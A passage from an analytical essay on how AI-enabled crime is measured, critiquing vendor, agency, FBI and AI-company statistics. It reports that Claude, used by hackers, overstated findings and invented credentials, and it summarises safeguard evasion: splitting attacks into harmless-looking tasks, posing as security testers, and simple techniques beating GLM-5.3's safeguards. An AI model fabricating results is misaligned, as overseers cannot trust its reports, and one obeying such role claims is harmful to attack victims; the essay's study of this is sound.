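MIT Sloan took the paper down after Beaumont and Hutchins attacked it. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported that it was replaced with a note saying the authors were updating it after recent reviews. Michael Siegel, the lead author, said its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that companies could prepare, and that "we should find a way to measure it". That aim is sensible, but his summary is odd because the paper had already put the share at 80.83%.

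MIT Sloan also rewrote its article about the research. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, keeps the advice and carries an editor's note that references to the paper have been removed. In May 2026, the note still described the paper as being updated.

Corrections like these may not reach the people who saw the original. Pixel Envy noticed that TechRadar had run the 80% claim as news before it reported the paper's withdrawal, both times under the same reporter's name. The withdrawal article said that "several outlets" had cited the paper but didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them, and the earlier article didn't link to the later one.

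### How one email filter's figure went worldwide

The MIT paper could be an outlier, so it helps to trace a very similar statistic in the ENISA survey. According to the survey's summary, AI-supported phishing "reportedly" made up more than 80% of the social engineering observed worldwide by early 2025. Social engineering means tricking people instead of breaking into machines, and it includes phone calls, text messages and fake job interviews as well as email.

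The summary gives no source. Eight pages later, Boutemeur and colleagues make the narrower claim that reportedly over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI to some extent, citing KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) in a footnote. KnowBe4 sells security training and an email filter called Defend, and the report draws on Defend's data. The report states that 82.6% of phishing emails "utilized AI". KnowBe4's press release is more careful, giving the figure as a share of the phishing emails the company had analysed.

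So a finding about the emails that one product analysed became a finding about all phishing emails, and then about all social engineering. The first step matters because KnowBe4's customers are organisations that pay for extra protection, so their inboxes are not a random sample. These customers often install Defend on top of another filter. If the first filter removes the crudest emails, the ones that Defend examines will be more polished than average. The second step has no support, because an email filter collects no data on phone calls.

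KnowBe4 also doesn't explain how it decided that an email had used AI. It reported AI use in 73.8% of all the phishing emails it analysed in 2024, and in 90.9% of those with features of "polymorphic" campaigns, in which criminals send many near-identical emails with small changes to get past filters. But the examples it prints are subject lines ending in random characters, such as "#0xbar#ag6qc", which a simple script can produce. If KnowBe4 took such variation as a sign of AI, it may have counted many emails that were written without it.

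A 2023 finding also gives reason for doubt. The email-security firm Egress, which KnowBe4 later bought, reported that AI detectors could not tell whether a chatbot or a person had written 71.4% of phishing emails. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Phishing Emails Almost Impossible to Detect, Report Finds* explained that most detectors need longer text, often at least 250 characters. KnowBe4's emails averaged 1,058 characters, so length may have been less of an obstacle, and its researchers may have had clues besides the wording. Nobody outside the company can check, because KnowBe4 has not published its method.

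ENISA has since corrected the survey's references, with edits logged in December 2025 and January 2026, but both versions of the 80% claim are still in the text. Researchers at Germany's Westfälische Hochschule found invented sources in two of the agency's reports from late 2025, and heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* reported that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were faulty. A check for invented sources would not have caught the problem with the 80% claim, because its footnote leads to a real KnowBe4 report.

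The figure has also gained authority through repetition. ENISA repeated the broadest version in advice to the public. KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* then quoted the same sentence from the survey. Someone who saw both might think a company and a public agency had reached the same conclusion independently, but both relied on one measurement by one email filter.

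Boutemeur and colleagues did use the word "reportedly", and they warn that more reporting of a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than a rise in attacks. Readers who repeat a headline number tend to omit such warnings.

### What a vendor's growth rate measures

Vendors also publish growth rates, which seem safer than shares because any constant error cancels out. If a company always misses half of the attacks, it will still get the trend right. The trouble is that the errors are rarely constant:

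AI attacks detected = customers × attacks per customer × share the product catches × share labelled as AI

Suppose a vendor gains 20% more customers, improves its product to catch a 10% larger share of attacks, and labels a 43% larger share of the attacks it catches as AI attacks because its analysts have learned what to look for. Its count of AI attacks rises by 89%, even though criminals attack each customer as often as before, with the same tools.

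CrowdStrike, one of the largest security companies, announced in the press release for its 2026 threat report that "AI-enabled attacks" had risen 89% (CrowdStrike, 2026). The report's own web page instead describes an 89% increase in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". The second wording suggests that CrowdStrike, like the MIT paper, counted attacks by groups it believed to use AI, whether or not they used it each time.

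A count of that kind can grow solely because a vendor discovers existing AI use. A vendor might know of ten groups using AI, each responsible for 100 attacks a year. If it learns the next year that nine more groups of the same size have been using a chatbot all along, its total rises 90%, from 1,000 attacks to 1,900, although no group has changed its behaviour. Some of CrowdStrike's increase is probably real, since criminals had better AI models in 2025 than in 2024, but readers can't tell how much from the percentage.

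TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) gives more detail, which makes the effect of definitions easier to see. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for police forces and banks, found that mentions of AI in scam reports had grown about 25-fold since 2022. But some came from victims who had asked ChatGPT whether they were being scammed. After TRM Labs removed those mentions, the growth was about 13-fold.

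Even the 13-fold figure covers more than crimes in which the offender used AI. It includes scams that use AI as bait, such as fake "AI trading bots", which a criminal can sell without using AI. About 17% of the cryptocurrency scams with active websites claimed to sell AI products. The starting year also affects the figure, because ChatGPT was released only at the end of November 2022 and a count that begins that year starts close to zero.

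In the same report, TRM Labs says that losses from AI scams jumped about 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but warns that this rests on a very small base and a single outsized report. To its credit, it includes that warning and publishes both growth figures. It also argues that even the narrower count is too low, because many victims never realise that a scammer used AI. The count may well be too low, but its growth could still be overstated, because victims may have become better at recognising AI since 2022.

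### What responders can and can't see

Bad statistics about AI don't show that criminals rarely use it. Even if the MIT figure were meaningless, the true share could still be anything from 0% to 100%. Besides criticising the method, Hutchins and Beaumont say that many of the gangs did not use AI, but their evidence for this also has limits. They can observe a gang's software, its servers and sometimes its chats, but they would find it much harder to rule out that a member asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, which would be enough to make the attack an AI-enabled crime in the broad sense.

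The disagreement is partly about what each side counts. Beaumont lists how intruders got in, and records of that may not mention AI even when it was used. If an employee fell for an email written by a chatbot and an intruder logged in with the stolen password months later, responders would record a stolen password. If a model wrote the code used to exploit an unpatched device, they would record an unpatched device.

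Responders also see a selected set of cases, because companies call them in only after an intrusion. The ENISA survey shows how much this could matter. Phishing in a broad sense, including phone calls and malicious advertisements, was the way in for about 60% of the cases it examined, and software vulnerabilities for 21.3%. But only 27% of the phishing cases led to a known intrusion, against nearly 70% of the vulnerability cases. Out of every 100 cases, that gives about 16 intrusions from phishing and 15 from vulnerabilities. Phishing, where AI-written text is most useful, was almost three times as common as the exploitation of vulnerabilities, yet a responder would meet the two about equally often. (The outcome of the other phishing cases is unknown, so the real gap could be larger.)

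Frauds that involve no intrusion don't reach responders in this way. Arup's chief information officer pointed out that the criminals took HK$200 million from the company without breaking into any systems. TRM Labs rates scams as the only type of cryptocurrency crime in which the use of AI is "mature", and puts hacking and ransomware a stage behind. The responders' argument is therefore much stronger for hacking than for fraud, and fraud makes up a large share of the cases in the incident databases.

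Beaumont and Hutchins were also describing the world of 2025, and AI ransomware may have appeared since. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed JadePuffer, which it described as the first documented ransomware attack run by an AI agent. According to TRM Labs, the attack began with a vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and the agent then explored the network, stole passwords, moved between machines, gained higher privileges and encrypted the files, with nobody directing the technical work.

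The operation had no reliable way for a victim to pay, and TRM Labs calls such cases early and largely experimental. TRM Labs also found that total ransom payments were flat or slightly down in 2025, although the number of active ransomware groups had grown by 21%. It says AI tools may have contributed to that growth but doesn't demonstrate a link.

Sysdig is also a vendor, and security companies have claimed firsts before. In 2025 ESET thought it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware in criminal hands, but the code came from a university research project, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. A single documented case is still easier to correct than a percentage, because other researchers can examine the code and recognise it, as happened with ESET's discovery. AI companies have also published accounts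 of similar attacks on their own models, but those accounts raise other problems.

Incident responders' reports from 2026 mostly support Beaumont on how attackers get in. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, has no product to sell. It responded to nine significant incidents in 2025, seven of which began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability. Its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* accordingly recommends prompt patching of internet-facing systems above everything else. Nine incidents is a very small sample, and the victims are unusual in that they interest spies more than thieves. CrowdStrike's much larger dataset points in a similar direction, since 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, as one would expect if many intruders simply log in.

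Neither organisation thinks AI is unimportant. CERT-EU says attackers increasingly used AI in 2025, and it expects AI-enabled social engineering to become much easier to carry out at scale. CrowdStrike's researchers found that attackers mainly used AI to improve existing methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. This is compatible with Beaumont's list, since stolen passwords and unpatched devices could remain the usual ways in while AI makes both easier to exploit.

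Both reports came out in 2026 but describe 2025, so they can't show whether attacks like JadePuffer have since become common. Annual reports covering 2026 may not show this either. JadePuffer got in through a software vulnerability, so a responder who recorded only the method of entry would classify it as a conventional attack.

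## The view that AI companies' own records are the best evidence

A victim often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and an incident responder usually has to infer it. The company that runs the model can check its provider records, meaning the logs and account data it holds on the use of its own models. These records include what the offender typed and what the model answered, so for a crime committed with that model, they can settle AI attribution, the judgement that AI was used in a given crime.

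Outsiders have to work harder than AI companies to detect misuse, and their conclusions are weaker. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity was highly confident that a hacking group with suspected links to China was using language models. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Volexity based this on the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, and said that no single clue could be conclusive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives much more direct evidence about a romance-scam network in Cambodia. At least one user gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice, and the scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract in a final payment.

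Provider records don't depend on a victim noticing anything, so they could contain many of the 8,800 crimes in the invented example that nobody detects or that nobody connects with AI. They also contain failed attempts and requests that the model refused, which hardly any other source covers.

A provider has to guess whether a crime took place. OpenAI said in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or building a website. In September 2026, Anthropic published a case about a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic was suspicious partly because of the institution behind the application, but it gave no details about that institution, as Combs noted in *AI has been misused for biological weapons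 research, surveillance and cyber attacks*. Readers can be confident that someone used Claude, Anthropic's model, but they can't judge whether that person was doing anything wrong.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known publishers of threat reports on their own models. OpenAI began publishing them in early 2024. Anthropic published case studies in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. That same month, Google released Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a sequel to a report from May. The tracker also covers misuse of other companies' tools, which Google could not have learned about from its own model's logs alone.

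The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have no well-known series of this kind, and neither does SpaceX's AI division, which makes Grok. If someone commits a crime with Grok, the company may have a full record of it, but the public will probably hear about it only if somebody else finds out.

The mix of published cases is a poor guide to the mix of crimes. OpenAI's February 2026 report contained seven case studies: four covert influence operations, two scams, and one set of accounts that drafted suspicious emails to American officials and analysts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, each described two more influence operations. Eight of the eleven cases were therefore influence operations, some of which may not have been crimes. Fraud dominates the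 malicious uses in the incident databases, so the difference probably reflects what OpenAI's investigators look for and choose to write about.

Anthropic finds offenders' accounts through automated safeguards and the work of its own investigators, who then decide which cases to describe. The company said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had identified. Under this kind of selective disclosure, a technique that is novel in one report may be routine by the next and no longer qualify. A type of crime could therefore disappear from the case studies because it had become common.

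### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies chosen for their novelty can't show a trend, but Anthropic has also published a statistical study. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the actions to the non-profit MITRE's standard catalogue of hacking techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

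Most of these offenders wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the offender's profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that a case with one part missing would still register. Someone who builds working malware but never, as far as Anthropic knows, uses it against anyone can score well above zero. The scores measure how concerning a case is, and Guru and colleagues say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half-year to 56.1% in the second.

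Guru and colleagues selected the 832 accounts because these had enough detail to match to the catalogue. They don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned for such activity in total. An offender who spends days inside a victim's network leaves far more detail than one who asks for a single phishing email, so the sample probably contains too many serious cases. That bias could explain the rise only if it grew during the year.

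The size of the change in selection that would be needed is easy to work out with odds:

odds in the sample = odds among all banned accounts × (chance of selecting a riskier account ÷ chance of selecting a low-risk account)

"Riskier" here means medium risk or higher. The odds that an account in the sample was riskier rose about 2.5-fold, from 33.5/66.5 = 0.50 in the first half-year to 56.1/43.9 = 1.28 in the second. If the true mix of accounts never changed, a 2.5-fold rise in the ratio in brackets would produce the entire increase. The table below shows how this could happen, using invented numbers except for the percentages in the last column.

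| Accounts | Riskier | Low-risk | Share riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banned, in each half-year | 335 | 665 | 33.5% |
| Selected in the first half | 134 (40%) | 266 (40%) | 33.5% |
| Selected in the second half | 201 (60%) | 157 (24%) | 56.1% |

A smaller shift would explain part of the rise. If selection was unbiased at first and the ratio then rose by half, the true share of riskier accounts went from 33.5% to 46%. Selection could also have shifted towards low-risk accounts, for example because Anthropic got better at spotting minor offenders. If the ratio halved, the true share rose to 72%.

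Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the increase, and the timing makes this plausible. Anthropic discovered a large espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, close to the midpoint of the study, and responded by improving its classifiers, the automated filters that detect cyber misuse. Better classifiers would probably catch more of the serious offenders. The risk scores also draw on Anthropic's classifiers, so identical behaviour might have scored higher in the second half-year than in the first.

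Some evidence suggests that behaviour changed, but it doesn't rule out a change in which accounts the classifiers picked out. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and that number should have grown if investigators had been seeing more of what each account did. But the number of techniques is only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27), so classifiers that picked out riskier offenders could have left the median at 16. The techniques also shifted towards work inside a victim's systems. Searches for user accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. This shift comes from the same selected accounts and would appear whether offenders changed their behaviour or the classifiers picked out different offenders.

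Some real increase seems likely, because AI models became much better at hacking during that year, but its size is unknown. Anthropic could estimate the size more precisely by running its current classifiers over the logs from early 2025, if it still has them, and scoring a random sample of banned accounts from each half-year.

Verizon included some of the results, based on 11 months of the data, in its 2026 report on data breaches, so that report doesn't independently confirm them.

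### The dispute over the GTG-1002 report

The campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 is the most disputed case in any of these reports. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. It described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

According to Anthropic, the hackers built a framework around Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude scanned networks, wrote code to exploit the weaknesses it found, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by value to spies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking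 in. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstated the number of organisations breached as at least 30.

Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work independently. It based the figure on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, without showing a calculation.

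It isn't clear what the percentage is a share of. Anthropic refers to "tactical operations" in one place and "tactical work" in another, and puts the human contribution at 10–20% of "total effort". Working time doesn't seem to be the measure. In one of the company's two worked examples, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. If Claude's shorter times go with the operator's shorter times, and longer with longer, people account for only about 3–5% of the working time in these examples. A count of requests would also favour the AI, because it made several a second at its busiest, while an operator's decision to break into a ministry might count as one.

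The word "tactical" also excludes a lot of human labour. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the 832-account study with two others, told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He said Claude moved from scanning to testing for weaknesses only after a person had reviewed its results. He thought the AI let an operator do work that would have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic also admits in its report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything.

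Academics who commented on the case disagreed more about how to describe it than about what had happened. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quoted Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen, who doubted the 90% figure and saw the attack as "a hybrid model" under human direction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details of the account plausible but thought it was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, said the attacks themselves were trivial but the AI's role in coordinating them was frightening.

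Security researchers objected more strongly to what the report left out. It contained no indicators of compromise, and Kevin Beaumont, the critic of AI ransomware statistics, said it gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done equally well. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

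Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had released many such models.

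Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators of compromise to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. The news site BleepingComputer also asked Anthropic for technical information and received no reply, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

Sharing the indicators privately helps the firms that receive them defend themselves, but it doesn't help anyone else check the report. Publishing them would not have settled the main argument either. A server address or file hash can confirm that an intrusion took place and perhaps link it to a known group, but only the logs could show whether Claude did 90% of the work or 30%. Easterly's request for prompts and failures was therefore much closer to what an outside check would require than the complaint about indicators.

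The figure influenced politics before anyone could check it. Five weeks after Anthropic published the report, it was a focus of House subcommittee members' questions at a cybersecurity hearing, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified there. He asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing information about AI threats, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported. Such channels would help defenders, but they would again leave the public with only the company's summary.

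### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's next collection of case studies, which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, was easier to check because it names malicious programs and includes indicators of compromise.

The best example is a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products began to detect it. The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed the Wi-Fi settings to send guests' traffic to its own servers. It could then offer guests malware disguised as something they needed to install or run. It was especially interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

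Microsoft had published a report on this method of theft and malware delivery in July, two months earlier, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Because a second company observed the same technique in different data, the case is hard to dismiss as an invention for publicity. Microsoft's report supports the account of how the hotel attacks worked, but the claim that Claude helped at every stage still rests on Anthropic's logs.

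Other details come only from the offenders' own claims. In a section on suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, Anthropic says that hackers who had broken into an energy company "claimed" they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes. One attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that the attacker was extorting. Such claims may be boasts, and an AI company that reads them in its logs often can't check them any better than a journalist could.

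The extra evidence did not satisfy everyone. Combs quoted a social media user who complained that Anthropic was again saying things nobody could verify. Combs also reported accusations that AI companies generate panic to show off their models' power.

### What the logs leave out

An offender who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware leaves no provider records. This gap matters more the better downloadable models are, since few criminals will accept much worse results in return for privacy.

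They no longer have to accept much worse models. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, compared downloadable models with closed ones, which are available only through their developers' services. On their measure of cyber ability, the best downloadable model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

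Providers can therefore count on seeing only crimes that need an AI ability less than about six months old. For other crimes, an offender can choose a model without logs, and such models already have dangerous abilities. Another study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack.

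In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. They compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete cyberattacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to trusted defenders. GLM-5.3 was therefore one of the strongest hacking tools available to an offender without access to Mythos, and using it leaves no record with its maker, Zhipu. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the two independent estimates of the gap make it believable.

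If offenders move to such models, provider records could show AI misuse falling while it rises. Suppose criminals commit 80% of AI-enabled crimes with monitored models one year and 50% the next, while the total grows by half. Providers would see about 6% fewer crimes, even if they detected the same share of those committed with their models. The most careful offenders would probably leave first, especially if companies tighten their safeguards, and those who stayed would look less dangerous on average.

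In one such case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the user later returned to have ChatGPT edit status reports. The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. They also described a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that used AI models running on the operators' own machines.

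Some sophisticated offenders stay, though. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that Chinese state hackers would normally build something in-house, and suspected that GTG-1002 had wanted to be seen. That may be true of some groups, but the Russian group in the September 2026 report also relied on Claude, and it seems unlikely that spies who worked so hard to hide their malware wanted publicity. Convenience is a simpler explanation for their use of Claude.

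Providers also miss offenders on their own services. GTG-1002 broke into several organisations before its sustained activity exposed it, and a quieter group might never have triggered an alarm. Fraud is probably harder to spot than hacking. OpenAI described one scam in which criminals posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, which millions of honest people also do. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That may mean the safeguards work, or that Anthropic missed the offenders.

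Stolen access complicates the count further. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole the keys that companies use to connect their software to AI models, and one used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the account belongs to a victim. Offenders can also hold many accounts or use several companies' models, so adding up banned accounts across companies would count some people more than once and miss others.

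Finally, most of the harm happens outside the AI company's platform. OpenAI knows what the Cambodian romance scammers asked ChatGPT to write, but it has no access to their bank accounts. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI says it can't verify either claim. A scam worker who reports to a supervisor has a reason to exaggerate. The fake lawyer case had at least some outside evidence, because the FBI and one of the impersonated law firms had publicly warned about the scam.

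### Reasons to publish misuse and reasons to hide it

An AI company can gain from revealing that criminals use its product. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, argued that the GTG-1002 report advertised Claude's abilities, since Chinese hackers had chosen it over Chinese models. Jones also argued that the report presented Anthropic as the responsible company in its industry. Companies that sell AI for cyber defence also benefit when customers fear AI attacks, as the security vendors do.

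A finding can suit a company's business more directly. One of the two operations described in OpenAI's June 2026 report spread the message that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on such data centres, so linking their critics to covert Chinese accounts helps its side of the argument. The finding may well be accurate, and OpenAI did call the debate legitimate. But the company holds the only full record and chose which of its many cases to publish.

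AI companies also have strong reasons to keep quiet about misuse. Jones cites research suggesting that scandals damage a company's image and sales, and says other AI companies often try to conceal the kind of detail that Anthropic publishes. Reports of misuse could encourage politicians to restrict the industry. By September 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced several bills to limit or halt AI research, although none had become law.

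These incentives don't cancel out, because they apply to different cases. A company gains most from publicizing a sophisticated attack that showed off its model and that its own staff stopped, and least from admitting that a crude fraud ran on its service for a year until the police alerted the company. Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation described in its September 2026 report, and OpenAI's case studies typically begin with the accounts it banned. Cases that a provider never caught, or caught only after someone else told it, would reveal the most about how much is missing from its records.

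## Whether anyone can tell that AI was used

Those who think AI-enabled crime is mostly hidden and those who think it is exaggerated disagree about whether it is worse to miss AI that an offender used or to see AI where there was none. Settling the argument would require knowing how often each mistake occurs, and that depends on what people can observe when they judge whether AI was used.

### What victims, investigators and platforms can see

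A victim sees or hears only what the offender sent. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by the email security company Barracuda, describes AI-written emails as typically more formal than those people write, with fewer grammatical errors. This average difference is little help in judging a single email. Suppose that chatbots write 15% of fraudulent emails, and that 90% of the chatbots' emails and half of people's contain no errors. Out of 1,000 fraudulent emails, chatbots would write 135 of the error-free ones and people 425, so an error-free email would have only a 24% chance of being written by AI. The fraudster may also have copied a real bank's email word for word.

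AI-generated voices are even harder to detect. In the experiment in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged that the speaker was the same in 83.3% of trials. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for clips of two different people with similar voices. The victim of a good clone therefore has little audible evidence that the voice is fake.

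The listeners may have done worse than a parent or spouse would. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people know the voices of partners and friends very well, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool them. On the other hand, a victim who believes the speaker has been in a car crash might be easier to fool than a listener in a laboratory. Victims who suspect AI have often inferred it afterwards, for example from learning that their daughter was safe at school when they got the call. They would draw the same conclusion if a sobbing accomplice had impersonated her.

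Investigators can also examine server logs, bank transfers and the malware itself, but competent code is no better proof of AI use than competent prose. Language models learned to program from code that people wrote, so their code can resemble a person's. Criminals with little skill have long relied on ready-made scripts, so a novice with a working program may have copied it. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found that many members of criminal programming forums claim to recognise AI-generated code by "tells" in its style and structure. Such claims are hard to check unless the programmer confesses. Firm evidence usually has to come from other sources, such as a seized laptop with the offender's prompts on it, or malware that sends instructions to a language model while it runs.

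The AI company has the prompts if the offender used its model. Email services and social networks don't, but they handle enough messages to estimate how often AI is used without being sure about any single message. Barracuda did this with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They trained detectors on emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025 and, according to Channel Insider, found AI in 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to pay. Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that the team had been pleasantly surprised that it could estimate the prevalence accurately.

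Almost nobody could have used ChatGPT to write an email before its release in November 2022, so when a detector labels an older email as AI-written, the label is almost certainly wrong. The share of older emails it mislabels gives its false-positive rate, which the researchers, unlike an individual victim, can then allow for in later months. This correction assumes that people still write as they did in 2022. If human fraudsters have since started writing like chatbots, or copying from one another's AI-written templates, the detector will make more mistakes.

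Coverage soon exaggerated the result. An automated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), extended the finding about spam to malicious emails in general, although the 14% figure is a clear counterexample. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* turned 51% into "almost all of your junk mail".

### The FBI's first count

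The largest official count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints among the 1,008,597 received in 2025. They accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and about $8.6 billion of losses overall.

| Type of complaint | All | AI-related | Share |
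|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |

Under the counting rule, which is in an appendix, a complaint is AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The complaint counts even if the offender didn't use AI, and nobody has to confirm whether they did. The same appendix describes labels of this kind as relating to the tool used in a crime, which is a stricter definition. The main text uses both meanings, referring to complaints "reporting AI-related information" and later to business email scams "involving AI".

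The rule can therefore catch the same irrelevant mentions of AI as TRM Labs' first count, such as fake "AI trading bots" and victims who asked ChatGPT for advice. Such bots are common bait in cryptocurrency scams, and about a third of the FBI's AI-related complaints, accounting for 74% of the losses, also mention cryptocurrency.

The FBI's count also misses every victim who didn't think of AI. A company hit by ransomware sees locked files and a ransom note, and has no reason to speculate about how the criminals wrote their software. Only 0.4% of ransomware victims who complained to the FBI mentioned AI. Siegel and colleagues put AI's share of ransomware attacks at 80.8%, but they counted every attack by any gang they linked to AI. Neither figure measures how often attackers used AI.

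The FBI says that analysts review complaints only "as appropriate" and that one person may file several. The crime types listed for AI add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves 8,868, or 40%, under no listed type. The equivalent table for all complaints omits about 24% of them, and the FBI doesn't explain either gap. It did not use the AI label before 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare with.

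People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Criminals may use AI less against older people, or older victims may be less likely to suspect it, and the complaints fit both explanations equally well.

The FBI leans towards the view that AI use is undercounted, saying the gap between $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would look the same if most investment fraudsters didn't use AI. The press went further. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, and SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". As with the incident databases, the figure is a floor only if the missed cases outweigh the mislabelled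 ones.

### How a small error rate decides the answer

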